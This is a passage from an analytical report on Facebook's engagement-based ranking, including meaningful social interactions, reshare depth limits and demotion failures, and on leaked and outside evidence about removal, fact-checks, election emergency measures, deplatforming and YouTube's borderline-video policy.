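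Critics thought the press had exaggerated the importance of the angry reaction. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline singled out anger even though all the new reactions had the same weight. The Cato Institute pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on which posts Facebook promoted. Both points are a fair defense of Facebook's intentions, but a reaction that is rare across the platform can still strongly affect the ranking of the posts that collect it, and those posts were worse than average.

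The rarity of angry reactions probably also explains why removing them from the formula didn't reduce activity. If so, we can't infer that activity would also have held up after a deep cut in the weight of comments, since comments carried more points and Facebook had adopted MSI largely to get more comments.

Reactions are also a flawed measure because their meaning varies from place to place. In December 2019, an employee warned that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult, but the formula still gave it the same value as a "love". Comments are just as ambiguous. People who commented that they disliked a post didn't know that the system would count this as meaningful engagement and show them more of the same.

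### Long chains of reshares

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts reshared from friend to friend until they reach people with no connection to the author, arguing that harmful posts could go viral before the company caught them. Social Media Today reported that, in a study of these chains, 38% of views of links containing misinformation came after two reshares, as did 65% of views of photos containing misinformation. For posts from Facebook pages in general, the figure was about 20%.

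These figures suggest that a limit on deep reshares would reduce views of misinformation the most, but would not eliminate it, and that plenty of harmless posts would also lose some readers. If a limit halved the views a post gets after two reshares and changed nothing else, views of photo misinformation would fall by about 33%, views of link misinformation by 19%, and views of page posts by 10%.

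A term in the ranking formula called downstream MSI had been adding to the problem. When Facebook decided whether to show someone a post, this term gave the post extra credit if people further down the chain were expected to comment on it or share it again. For example, suppose a cousin's wedding photo gets 3 points for the interactions Facebook expects from the viewer and 0.5 for those it expects downstream, while a rumor about a vaccine gets 2 and 4. The rumor ranks higher, by 6 to 3.5. Without the downstream term, the photo ranks higher, by 3 to 2.

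In early tests, reducing the downstream term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg that the company extend it to other subjects. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote to colleagues in April. She added that he was open to testing the idea, but that the company would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

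That condition meant that a proposal to fix MSI would be judged by its effect on MSI. The proposal was meant to stop rewarding a kind of interaction that Facebook's researchers had linked to falsehood, so a large fall in MSI could have meant that the change was working. There was some reason for the condition, since MSI also included conversations between friends, and a company may reasonably want to know what it is giving up. But Facebook would have needed another measure, such as whether users thought the feed had improved, to tell whether a fall in MSI was good or bad. The published accounts of the memo don't give the size of tradeoff that would have counted as "material", and the memo is Stepanov's record of a meeting, not Zuckerberg's.

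A leaked post announcing Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* describes a broader test, in countries that the company considered at risk of violence. It compared three changes that ignored what a post was about:

- a speed limit, which slowed posts that were moving quickly down a chain of reshares
- a demotion for posts that were two or more reshares away from the original
- the removal of downstream MSI from the ranking of all posts.

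For one month, each change went to about 1% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with another 1% as a comparison group. The team planned to track inflammatory posts, misinformation and "essential content", as well as MSI and the number of visits to the app.

The team said it preferred such blunt measures because third-party fact-checkers and classifiers missed a lot in these countries. It also said that in crises such as those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, limits applied regardless of content had caught more of the posts that could lead to violence than any other method. The team considered such limits easier to defend than judgments about individual posts.

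Facebook had already removed downstream MSI for civic and health posts only, a change that relies on a classifier to recognize those posts. In the same post, the team wrote that the civic classifier had poor coverage in many at-risk countries. A formula that applies only to some subjects therefore shares one of moderation's problems, protecting people least where the company's software is worst at classifying posts in their language or about their politics.

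The announcement calls the effects of all three measures on misinformation "proven", but it gives no figures, and the evidence is behind links to Facebook's internal network. One employee asked whether the data on deep reshares and misinformation came only from the United States. A colleague replied that the depth limit had already worked against inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and that the new experiment would provide stronger data. The post includes the plan for that experiment but no results.

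Even a large change in what people see may not change what they think. *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that over three months during the 2020 US election, reshared content increased the amount of political news in people's feeds without detectably affecting their beliefs or opinions.

### Facebook's defense and the gaps in the leaks

In the fall of 2021, as the documents were becoming public, Facebook sent its staff a memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. It defended the 2018 change as the product of research on well-being but conceded that, as a side effect, users were more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. It mainly argued that ranking on one platform can't explain the polarization of whole societies. American polarization began growing decades before social media, it has fallen in some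 countries where social media is popular, and misinformation also spreads on WhatsApp, which doesn't rank messages.

These are good arguments against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarization. But the memo doesn't address the narrower claim in the leaked research, that MSI changed what publishers and parties found worth posting. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to addressing it when he told The Wall Street Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and limit the damage. This is true, though several of the rejected or delayed corrections came from that team.

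The leaks are themselves biased toward problems, because Haugen had worked on civic integrity, and a team whose job is to find problems produces many documents about them. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, put the collection at more than 1,300 documents. They published a selection in batches after outside experts had reviewed and redacted them. A Facebook spokesperson told CBS News that the company runs ranking experiments constantly. Nobody outside the company can say how many of those experiments quietly improved the feed, or how often Zuckerberg approved a correction that reduced engagement.

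Even a complete archive would have a gap, because the 2018 launch left no comparison group. Facebook's best measurements therefore come from small, short tests on readers, and its evidence on authors is mostly complaints.

### Less politics, and then more

On February 10, 2021, a month after the attack on the US Capitol, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced in *Political Content in Feeds* that Facebook would test ways of showing people less politics. That August, the company began to give less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and more to how likely they were to give it negative feedback. The change Stepanov announced was similar to the one that Zuckerberg had declined to extend sixteen months earlier. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects, the drawbacks of engagement-based measures now outweighed the benefits.

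In May 2022, Facebook reported that people in the tests said they saw less content they didn't find valuable. It gave no figures and didn't say whether they saw more content they did find valuable. The company adopted the change worldwide that July. In April 2023, it said it was moving further from engagement and toward surveys of what people found informative or worth their time.

In January 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported on a harsher plan that Facebook had pursued at the same time. According to the extract on Election Law Blog, Zuckerberg and the board had grown tired of accusations of bias by late 2021, and they chose the most drastic of a range of options, which was to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. This went well beyond cutting the weight of comments and shares, because it would demote a calm and accurate report about an election along with the insults.

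When Facebook tested the plan in the United States and Canada, views of publishers it rated as high quality fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell, and users disliked the change. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite 'high and inefficient' costs*, which also draws on the Journal, reports that engagement for outlets such as CNN and Fox News fell by 40% to 60%. Zuckerberg ended the plan by late June 2022, and a few weeks later the company adopted the milder change everywhere.

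Politics fell from 6% of feed views around the 2020 election to under 3%, according to the Journal's figures, quoted by Social Media Today. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since interest in politics peaks at a presidential election. Company spokeswoman Dani Lever said in a statement that users had wanted less politics while still being able to engage with it, and that Facebook had tested various ways to achieve this (The Washington Times, 2023).

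Outsiders have since checked part of this story. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) compares more than five million posts by 40 American news organizations, which drew nearly eight billion reactions, with posts from 21 pages that don't publish news, such as Walmart's and the NFL's. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news posts fell by 78%, while reactions to the other pages rose by 78%. Relative to the other pages, news lost about seven-eighths of its reactions. News organizations weren't posting less, and Facebook wasn't losing users, so the ranking changes are the most likely explanation. The fall was far larger than the one after the MSI change in 2018.

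Talaga and colleagues found that low-quality outlets suffered most, which seems to contradict the Journal's report that high-quality publishers lost more views in Facebook's internal research. Both findings could be right, because the internal result concerns a short-lived plan in two countries, whereas the decline in the study ran from 2021 to 2024. The milder change was in force for much more of that time. Low-quality outlets had also been getting about three times as many reactions per post as high-quality ones, so they had more to lose from a formula that stopped rewarding heated responses. But the study measures reactions, not views. The researchers checked that the two are related, but a formula that favors less provocative posts could reduce reactions more than it reduces reading.

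In January 2025, Meta, Facebook's parent company, reversed its policy of showing less political content. Zuckerberg said that people had asked for less politics because it stressed them, but that the company was now hearing that they wanted it back. Reactions to news then rose, especially for low-quality outlets. The few publishers interviewed for Media Operator's *Meta's Content Policy Reversal Makes Almost No Difference for News Pubs* had not seen the extra traffic they might have hoped for. Reactions can rise without traffic rising because people can react to a headline without opening the article.

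## Leaked Facebook evidence on removal, demotion and emergency measures

While some Facebook employees argued about the points for comments and reshares, others tried to limit the damage without changing those points. They deleted or demoted posts and prepared emergency measures for the 2020 US election. The leaks include estimates that these efforts caught little, but also signs that demotion worked when the company applied it firmly.

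### How much hate speech Facebook caught

In mid-2019, a senior engineer at Facebook estimated that its automated systems removed posts that accounted for 2% of the views of hate speech that broke its rules. He thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change in strategy. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which excerpts a Wall Street Journal article, reports that in March 2021 another team put the figure at 3% to 5% for hate speech and 0.6% for violence and incitement.

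*Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, quotes what appears to be the same 2019 estimate, but describes it as the share of hate speech that Facebook took any action against. The Journal's version is narrower because it leaves out posts that Facebook only demoted and posts that people rather than software decided to remove.

Facebook publicly cited a proactive rate of over 97%, meaning that its software had found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. If users publish 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 20, 19 of which its software found first, the proactive rate is 95%, even though 980 posts are still up. The rate rises when users report less. According to Fox Business, Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and made changes that reduced the number of complaints,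 which made the software look more successful.

Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed the criticism in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). He accepted that the proactive rate doesn't show what the company misses, and said that people should judge the company by prevalence, the share of content views that are views of hate speech. Prevalence was about 0.05%, or 5 views in 10,000, and had almost halved over three quarters. At that rate, someone who looks at 200 posts a day would see hate speech once every ten days on average, though some people surely see far more of it than others.

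The two sets of figures are compatible, because hate speech can be a tiny part of what people see even if Facebook removes very little of it. Rosen said the company sets a high bar for automatic removal because it doesn't want to delete posts that describe or condemn hate speech. When its software flags a post with less confidence, the company demotes the post or stops recommending the group or page behind it.

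If automated removal dealt with only 3% to 5% of hate-speech views, it probably can't explain most of a fall of nearly half. Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, attributed part of the fall to changes that reduced problematic content in News Feed. So demotion and other ranking changes may have done more than deletion. But the share of views can understate the effect of removal, because a post that software deletes within seconds gets almost no views.

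Gizmodo quotes an internal Facebook presentation in which an employee wrote that fact-checkers were fairly slow and didn't check many posts, even in the United States. Facebook often caught false posts only after they had spread widely, and never caught many others. In most countries it had no fact-checkers. Fact-checkers also had no access to private groups, which accounted for most of the political content that users saw in groups.

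### Why demotion could fail

Demotion should help with both problems, since Facebook can demote a post on suspicion, but it can fail on posts with very high scores. Halving a post's score was usually enough to push it far down the feed. The average post scored a few hundred, according to Merrill and Oremus, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving a score of a billion still leaves enough to put the post at the top of anyone's feed. One employee called it a "scary thought" that civic demotions were not working.

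Halving can fail at ordinary scores too. In the earlier example, the post about a local political row had 420 points and the puppy photo had 155. If we treat these points as ranking scores, halving the first leaves 210, so the political post still ranks above the puppy photo. Facebook would have to cut the political post's score by more than 63% to reverse the order.

Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* describes an internal report from October 2019, which found that even a 90% demotion couldn't offset the boosts some posts received, because the ranking system had multiplied their scores by hundreds. A post boosted 300-fold would still have 30 times its original score after a 90% demotion. The report includes the line "I worry that Feed is becoming an arms race."

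Facebook wanted people to use live video, so its ranking weight could reach 600 times. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, the company capped the weight at 60. For a video at the old maximum, the cap was equivalent to a 90% demotion, but it didn't require a classifier to judge the video first.

These failures came more from multiplying scores than from demotion itself. Facebook could have capped scores before demoting anything, or moved each suspect post down by a fixed number of places.

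Even with such repairs, product teams could undo a demotion while pursuing their own targets. In December 2020, a departing Facebook employee, who had also written the internal memo *Political Influences on Content Policy*, criticized a plan to penalize the part of a post's score that came from later reshares. The employee believed that Facebook still judged product teams' experiments by total engagement, without applying the penalty. If the penalty suppressed a popular kind of clickbait, an engineer could therefore get good results by finding another signal that brought the clickbait back. The employee was criticizing one proposal, but the argument seems to apply to any demotion not counted in product teams' targets, which an engineer could undo without knowing it existed.

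### Signs that demotion worked

The most useful evidence for demotion comes from a bug. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) reported that in October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in News Feed. The system was distributing posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly faulted, instead of suppressing them, and views of these posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the bug on March 11, 2022.

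If views rose by 30% when demotion failed, demotion had normally been cutting them by about 23%. This could be an underestimate because, according to the internal report, up to half of News Feed views were exposed to the problem. If the whole increase came from half of the views, those views rose by 60%, and demotion had normally been cutting them by about 38%. The 23% figure could also be an overestimate, since 30% was the peak, and the bug may have promoted some posts as well as failing to demote them.

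Meta confirmed five episodes. It said they coincided with "small, temporary increases" in its internal metrics and had no meaningful long-term effect, and that the bug didn't affect posts that met its threshold for deletion. The Verge's sources give no comparison group, but a coincidence is unlikely because the engineers traced the repeated surges to a fault in demotion.

Other company figures are higher. Meta's analyses found that its classifiers could reduce the reach of viral hoaxes by more than 90%, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. This doesn't conflict with the 2022 failure, because the figure covers hoaxes that resemble known false stories, while the failure involved everything that repeat offenders posted.

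Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that users were more likely to call widely seen posts bad. Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts. People saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. Facebook then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly, which left more of the bad posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce visits or time spent. It approved this second version.

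### Emergency measures around the 2020 election

Before the election, Facebook's civic integrity team prepared 63 "break the glass" measures to slow the spread of dangerous posts. A staff draft from the January 6th Committee (2023), the congressional inquiry into the Capitol attack, gives dates for some of them.

| Measure | Started (2020) | Ended | After January 6, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
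| Demoting posts in proportion to the predicted chance that they broke certain rules | October 20 | December 3 | Restored until January 25 |
| Leaving low-quality news pages out of suggestions of pages to follow | October 22 | December 10 | Restored until February 16 |
| Freezing comments in groups with many hateful or violent ones | October | December 1 | Restored until January 29 |
| Demoting videos on civic topics from low-quality news pages | October 12 | Not ended | Still in force |

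Under the first measure, a post with a 5% chance of breaking the rules lost 5% of its score, so Facebook could demote a post slightly on weak suspicion. The measure would have put the political row below the puppy only if the classifier had estimated a more than 63% chance that the row broke a rule.

Several days after the election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to publishers' "news ecosystem quality" (NEQ) scores, the measure that employees liked best. Facebook based these secret scores on signals about the quality of a publisher's journalism, and they normally had little influence on the feed. Up to 70% of the posts from pages that sought to delegitimize the election came from publishers with low scores.

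CNN, NPR and The New York Times became more visible, while Breitbart on the right and Occupy Democrats on the left became less so. This was closer to a new ranking objective than to moderation, as this report uses those terms, because the score affected every publisher to varying degrees. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, but Rosen said there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent.

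Facebook reversed the change in December, after about a month. A spokesman told The New York Times, in an article carried by the Deccan Herald, that the change had been a temporary way to limit inaccurate claims about the election. The published accounts don't include the size of the shift in views or its effect on the time people spent on Facebook. But they do show that the company could visibly change the news in people's feeds within days, without deciding whether each story was true.

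The company's broader argument for ending the emergency was that its metrics for violent incitement, which had risen by as much as 45% after the vote, were back to normal by early December. This is weak evidence that people no longer needed the protection, since the emergency measures may have caused the drop. Staff also switched off three of the measures early by mistake, including the comment freeze, and the company decided that restoring them wasn't "worth the risk".

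The committee's draft counts at least 34 measures that Facebook rolled back. An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) gives a maximum of 22, based on an internal spreadsheet.

Facebook also struggled to contain election-fraud claims by removing groups in the same weeks. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021) reports that the first group claiming Democrats had stolen the election had more than 360,000 members when Facebook banned it on November 5. Its members moved to other groups, and nearly all the fastest-growing groups on Facebook were soon part of the same movement. Facebook limited each member to 100 invitations a day and then to 30, but the groups kept growing. 0.3% of members sent 30% of the invitations. Facebook also had no rule against falsely claiming that an election was illegitimate, so moderators had to wait for a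 group to break some other rule.

An internal report later concluded that Facebook had focused on individual groups and overlooked the features that helped all of them grow. This is roughly what one would expect if a company removes posts and groups one at a time while demand for them stays high. The finding doesn't show that a different ranking objective would have stopped the movement, which also had the president's support and sympathetic coverage elsewhere. Facebook denied any responsibility for the attack and said it had kept the measures it still needed in place well into February.

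### Hiding like counts

Facebook also tested a remedy that changed neither the posts nor the ranking objective. Project Daisy hid like counts on other people's posts but let users see the counts on their own. The aim was to make teenagers less anxious about likes, and according to internal documents it would also signal that the company "cares about wellbeing". *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, reproduces the results.

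On Instagram, the change reduced revenue by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. Likes fell by 1.2%, comments by 2.1% and time spent by 0.3%. In the test's seventh week, Facebook also surveyed about 5,500 younger users, apparently on a five-point scale.

| Average answer | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much they cared about likes on their posts | 2.92 | 2.80 |
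| How often they compared their likes with other people's | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How easily they could see which posts were popular | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| How good they felt when looking at their feed | 3.52 | 3.51 |

The survey supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that Daisy had positive effects on teenagers' well-being. Younger users compared likes a little less and thought hiding the counts would make Instagram better, but they didn't feel any better when looking at their feeds. Many people also used like counts to decide what was worth reading.

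Internal researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram in March 2020, while admitting their findings left it "a judgment call". Enthusiasm from policymakers, journalists and academics swayed them. They recommended dropping Daisy on Facebook, where likes weren't a major concern for most users. A later document discussed blocking the Instagram launch because Daisy had missed commercial targets, including revenue.

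Instagram finally released the feature in May 2021, switched off by default. The company said that some people found hidden counts helpful and others found them annoying, and the survey supports this. But a setting that few people turn on can do little to change how teenagers compare themselves with one another.

### Accusations of political bias

Much of the internal conflict was over which publishers a remedy would hurt. In 2019, Facebook's news team proposed giving more weight to surveys of how informative users found different news sources. The proposal would have changed the ranking formula for all news, but the company blocked it, mainly because the change would hurt certain low-quality publishers and invite accusations of anti-conservative bias.

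Moderation met the same objection. Roose and colleagues report that policy executives vetoed a plan to notify people who had interacted with false stories, because the notices would have gone disproportionately to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Another tool demoted "hate bait", posts that provoke hateful comments without breaking the rules themselves. The policy team restricted the tool to Facebook groups after finding that, on pages, it would mainly affect right-wing publishers.

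Rosen denied that politics had decided either case. He said the notices had worked less well than hoped. He also said that demoting pages for hateful comments could punish publishers for what their followers wrote, or let opponents sabotage a page by flooding it with abuse. This is a serious objection to demoting pages that way, whatever the policy team's motives were.

The *Political Influences* memo has more direct evidence. It reports that in early 2020, the public policy team, which deals with governments, had repeatedly contested the labeling of publishers as repeat spreaders of misinformation. Most of these cases concerned large conservative publishers, including Breitbart and PragerU. One request warned that a publisher was "extremely sensitive" and had publicly alleged bias before. In July 2020, staff vetoed changes to group recommendations because a drop in distribution might prompt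 accusations of bias during the election.

The author wanted a firewall between the people who deal with politicians and the people who decide what users see. One colleague replied that Facebook was already removing too much speech, and another feared that the firewall could speed the company's demise.

Facebook told Cameron and colleagues that it had not built News Feed changes and then withheld them because of their effect on any one party. A neutral rule can have unequal effects. If one side shares more misinformation, a rule against misinformation will penalize that side more, even if moderators apply it fairly. Unequal effects therefore don't prove bias, but they do create political problems.

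Haugen blamed the early end of the emergency measures on a preference for growth over safety. Former investigators for the January 6th Committee disagreed in Just Security, writing that around the 2020 election, proposals for bold action were more likely to meet political resistance than explicitly financial resistance. Both motives appear in the documents. Facebook weakened the "bad for the world" demotion because it reduced visits, and held back the news survey and the hate-bait tool because it feared Republican complaints.

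In August 2024, Zuckerberg told Congress that Meta would stop demoting posts that were waiting for a fact-check, which had been its main protection against delays in fact-checking. In January 2025, according to Platformer, Meta told its ranking teams to stop penalizing misinformation in the United States altogether. Meta said publicly that it had been demoting too much content based on predictions that it might break the rules. Platformer thought Meta was trying to please the incoming Trump administration.

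## Outside studies of removal, fact-checks and warning labels

Facebook's figures suggest that demotion sharply reduced the reach of demoted posts, while automated systems removed posts that accounted for only a few percent of hate-speech views. Outside researchers rarely know which posts a platform has acted on, and they usually count likes and shares because they can't see views. They have still learned a good deal by comparing activity before and after policy changes and by running experiments.

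### Effect on a post and effect on a platform

A remedy can work well on the posts it touches and barely change what people see overall. Its effect on the whole platform is roughly

reduction in harmful views = coverage × share of views still to come × cut in those views

Coverage here means the share of harmful views that go to posts the platform acts on. Suppose false posts would get 1 million views in a week. The table uses invented numbers to compare fact-checkers, who are slow but cut a post's remaining views by 80%, with a classifier that cuts them by only 40% but acts sooner and on more posts.

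| | Fact-checkers | Classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | 20% | 60% |
| Share of views still to come | 50% | 90% |
| Cut in those views | 80% | 40% |
| Views prevented | 80,000 | 216,000 |
| Reduction across the platform | 8% | 21.6% |

The classifier is half as effective on each remaining view but prevents almost three times as many views. The formula leaves out replacement, which happens when people who miss one false post find another. If they do so half the time, both reductions halve. Researchers disagree more about coverage and replacement than about whether a remedy works on a given post.

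### Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation

In December 2020, Facebook announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and two months later it extended the policy to vaccines in general. In *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) followed 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines. They used data from the year before mid-November 2020 to forecast posts and engagement, then compared the forecast with actual activity up to February 2022.

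| | Posts compared with forecast | Total engagement compared with forecast | 95% range for engagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antivaccine pages | −51% | −27% | −72% to +90% |
| Antivaccine groups | −68% | +33% | +5% to +69% |
| Provaccine pages | −28% | −22% | −31% to −12% |
| Provaccine groups | +15% | +9% | −3% to +23% |

By the end of the study, Facebook had removed 37 of the 114 antivaccine pages and 12 of the 102 provaccine ones. But total engagement with antivaccine posts did not measurably fall. In the groups, posts fell by two-thirds while engagement rose by a third, which implies that the average remaining post drew about four times the forecast engagement.

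The result for pages is weaker than it sounds, because the range includes both a large fall and a large rise. The result for groups is firmer, although the increase was not statistically significant relative to the change in provaccine groups, of which the researchers had only eight.

The forecast is also a problem because it comes from a year when nobody could yet get a COVID-19 vaccine. Vaccination then became daily news, and engagement would probably have risen a lot without any policy. The study therefore shows that removal didn't bring engagement below its earlier trend, but removal may still have had some effect. Provaccine pages and groups are a fair comparison only if the news affected both sides equally.

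The evidence on replacement is more persuasive. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, which moderate less, became about three times as common in the antivaccine pages and groups. On the remaining pages, the odds that a post alleged severe vaccine reactions rose by 41%. Broniatowski and colleagues' simulation fitted the data best when it assumed that removals moved demand to the surviving pages and groups. They attribute this to Facebook's structure. Pages link to one another and can run groups, and group members can repost the same material, so closing one route leaves several open.

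### Twitter's account bans after January 6, 2021

In the days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter banned Donald Trump and about 70,000 other accounts. McCabe and colleagues (2024) studied the effect by tracking a panel of more than 500,000 Twitter users from June 2020 to February 2021. Miller and Hendrix (2024) report in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* that the daily share of posts linking to misinformation had stayed high since the November election, then dropped sharply right after the bans.

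Part of the drop is automatic, since a banned account can't post. But users who had followed the banned accounts also shared less misinformation, and some people left Twitter voluntarily. The panel had about 650 users who shared QAnon conspiracy material before the bans and about 200 two weeks later.

This is some of the best outside evidence for moderation, but the researchers couldn't reliably estimate the size of the effect because so much else was happening that week. Manoel Ribeiro, who studies moderation, told Miller and Hendrix that the paper's methods were strong but that it covered only one platform. Banned users tend to move to services such as Telegram and Gab, so misinformation may have increased there.

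A longer study challenges even the success on Twitter. In *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) collected more than 400 million tweets from February 2020 to December 2022 and sorted the accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom. The share of vaccine tweets from the community around Trump's account fell sharply after the bans and stayed low, but other right-wing communities grew. From March 2021, when Twitter adopted a "five strikes" rule for medical misinformation, the odds that a vaccine tweet came from right-wing influencers were 3.6 times the forecast, and the odds for right-wing commentators were 2.7 times the forecast.

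Over the whole period, vaccine-skeptical communities' share of vaccine tweets rose from about 25% to about 60%. Their tweets also spread further, rising from one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200. Broniatowski and colleagues write that banning accounts "appears to be counterproductive".

That conclusion goes beyond the data. A community's share of vaccine tweets rises when everyone else loses interest, and by late 2022 many vaccinated people probably had little left to say about vaccines, while opponents were still fighting mandates. Comparing skeptics with vaccine supporters doesn't solve this, because the supporters are the ones likely to have lost interest. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say more cautiously that their results are consistent with an ineffective policy but don't show that the policy caused the increases. Still, the study is a good reason to doubt that the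 drop in early 2021 lasted.

McCabe and colleagues counted links to misinformation on any subject over a few weeks, whereas Broniatowski and colleagues studied one subject over almost three years. Both found that bans silenced their targets, and the dispute is over whether others took their place.

In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) followed 1,778 accounts belonging to people who had answered a political survey in 2020, and scored each account daily by the political leaning of the news it shared. Users moved further apart immediately after the bans, by about the distance between *The Washington Post* and *HuffPost*, then drifted back toward the center over the following year. Similar accounts on Reddit didn't follow this pattern. But 443 of the Twitter accounts were inactive by April 2022,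 and these were more likely to belong to conservatives, so the drift may partly reflect which users stayed active.

### An experiment that hid toxic posts

None of these studies could assign moderation at random. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) did so with a browser extension that 742 people installed on their computers. After recording for two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from one of two groups, without telling them. It hid anything that a classifier predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic.

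Over six weeks, the extension hid 7% of what these users would have seen and cut the average toxicity of the text on their screens by 73%. The average toxicity of their own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid anything they wrote.

In the vaccine studies, replacement probably made the overall effect smaller than the number of removed posts would suggest. Hiding toxic posts across a whole platform could instead have a larger effect than in the experiment, because if everyone wrote less toxic comments, there would be less to hide. The experiment couldn't test this because its participants were a tiny fraction of the people they were talking to. It also didn't measure the resentment that real moderation can cause, because people didn't know that the extension had hidden their posts.

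Platforms would lose money by making this improvement. Users spent 9% less time on Facebook, or about 1.3 minutes less a day, and saw 27% fewer ads there and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other sites, mostly other social media. A company that cleans up its platform when others don't may therefore lose some of its users' time to competitors.

People can spend less time on a site without liking it less. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. People found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one, and there were signs that they wanted more money to read such posts again. They found a profane post more entertaining than a neutral one. A single toxicity threshold hides both kinds, so it probably removes some material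 that people dislike but are drawn to, and some that they enjoy.

### Penalties for repeat offenders

Facebook demotes groups and websites that repeatedly share misinformation. A Facebook employee told a journalist that two strikes within 90 days could trigger the penalty. *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites* used lists of fact-checked links to identify periods when publishers had probably reached that threshold, and compared their engagement during those periods with their engagement at other times.

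| Publishers studied | Typical change in engagement per post or article |
| --- | --- |
| 275 websites with widely shared false articles | −41% |
| 168 websites from another fact-checking list | −47% |
| 138 groups that shared false links | −31% |
| Groups that announced they had been penalized | −16% |

These figures are in the same range as the estimate from Facebook's 2021–22 ranking bug, which implied that demotion had been cutting views by roughly a quarter to a third. The study may understate the effect, because outsiders had to guess when each penalty began. It may also overstate the effect, because a site's engagement would tend to fall back after a false story went viral even without a penalty.

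Total engagement with the penalized groups did not decline during 2021. Total engagement with the websites fell from mid-2020, but it also fell on Twitter, where Facebook's penalty didn't apply. So there is good evidence that demotion reduced engagement with individual posts, but no sign that it shrank the audience of repeat offenders over time.

The groups hardly changed their behavior either. Among 81 groups that had announced a penalty, the typical share of links going to low-credibility sites was 10% both before and after. An administrator could cancel a strike by deleting the post, so groups could escape the penalty without sharing fewer falsehoods later. The study recommends that Facebook keep half a strike on record in such cases and look at behavior over more than 90 days.

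### YouTube's borderline videos

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. It gave flat-earth claims and phony miracle cures as examples. The videos would stay on the site. Outside evaluators judge a sample of videos, giving up to nine opinions on each, and YouTube trains models on their judgments.

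That December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* claimed that the time Americans spent watching such videos after a recommendation had dropped 70%. That figure counts only recommendations from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. It leaves out people who subscribed or arrived through a link on another site, so it doesn't show how much total viewing fell.

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) independently checked the claim in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. Every day for 15 months, they collected the videos that YouTube recommended after the latest uploads from more than a thousand news and information channels. They used a classifier to estimate how many promoted conspiracy theories, and 78% of the videos it flagged actually did. Conspiracy videos' share of recommendations peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and briefly fell to 3% in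 mid-2019, which is broadly consistent with YouTube's figure.

The result looks worse when Faddoul and colleagues give more weight to recommendations that appear beside popular videos. On that measure, conspiracy recommendations began to rise again after May 2019, and by early 2020 they were only 40% less common than at the time of YouTube's announcement. YouTube made the announcement shortly after these recommendations had peaked, so some decline was likely anyway. Because the researchers collected recommendations without logging in, they couldn't see what YouTube showed to people with a history of watching conspiracy videos.

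YouTube rarely recommended videos on miracle cures, the flat earth and 9/11, the three subjects it had named in public, but it still regularly recommended videos on prophecies, alien visitors and QAnon.

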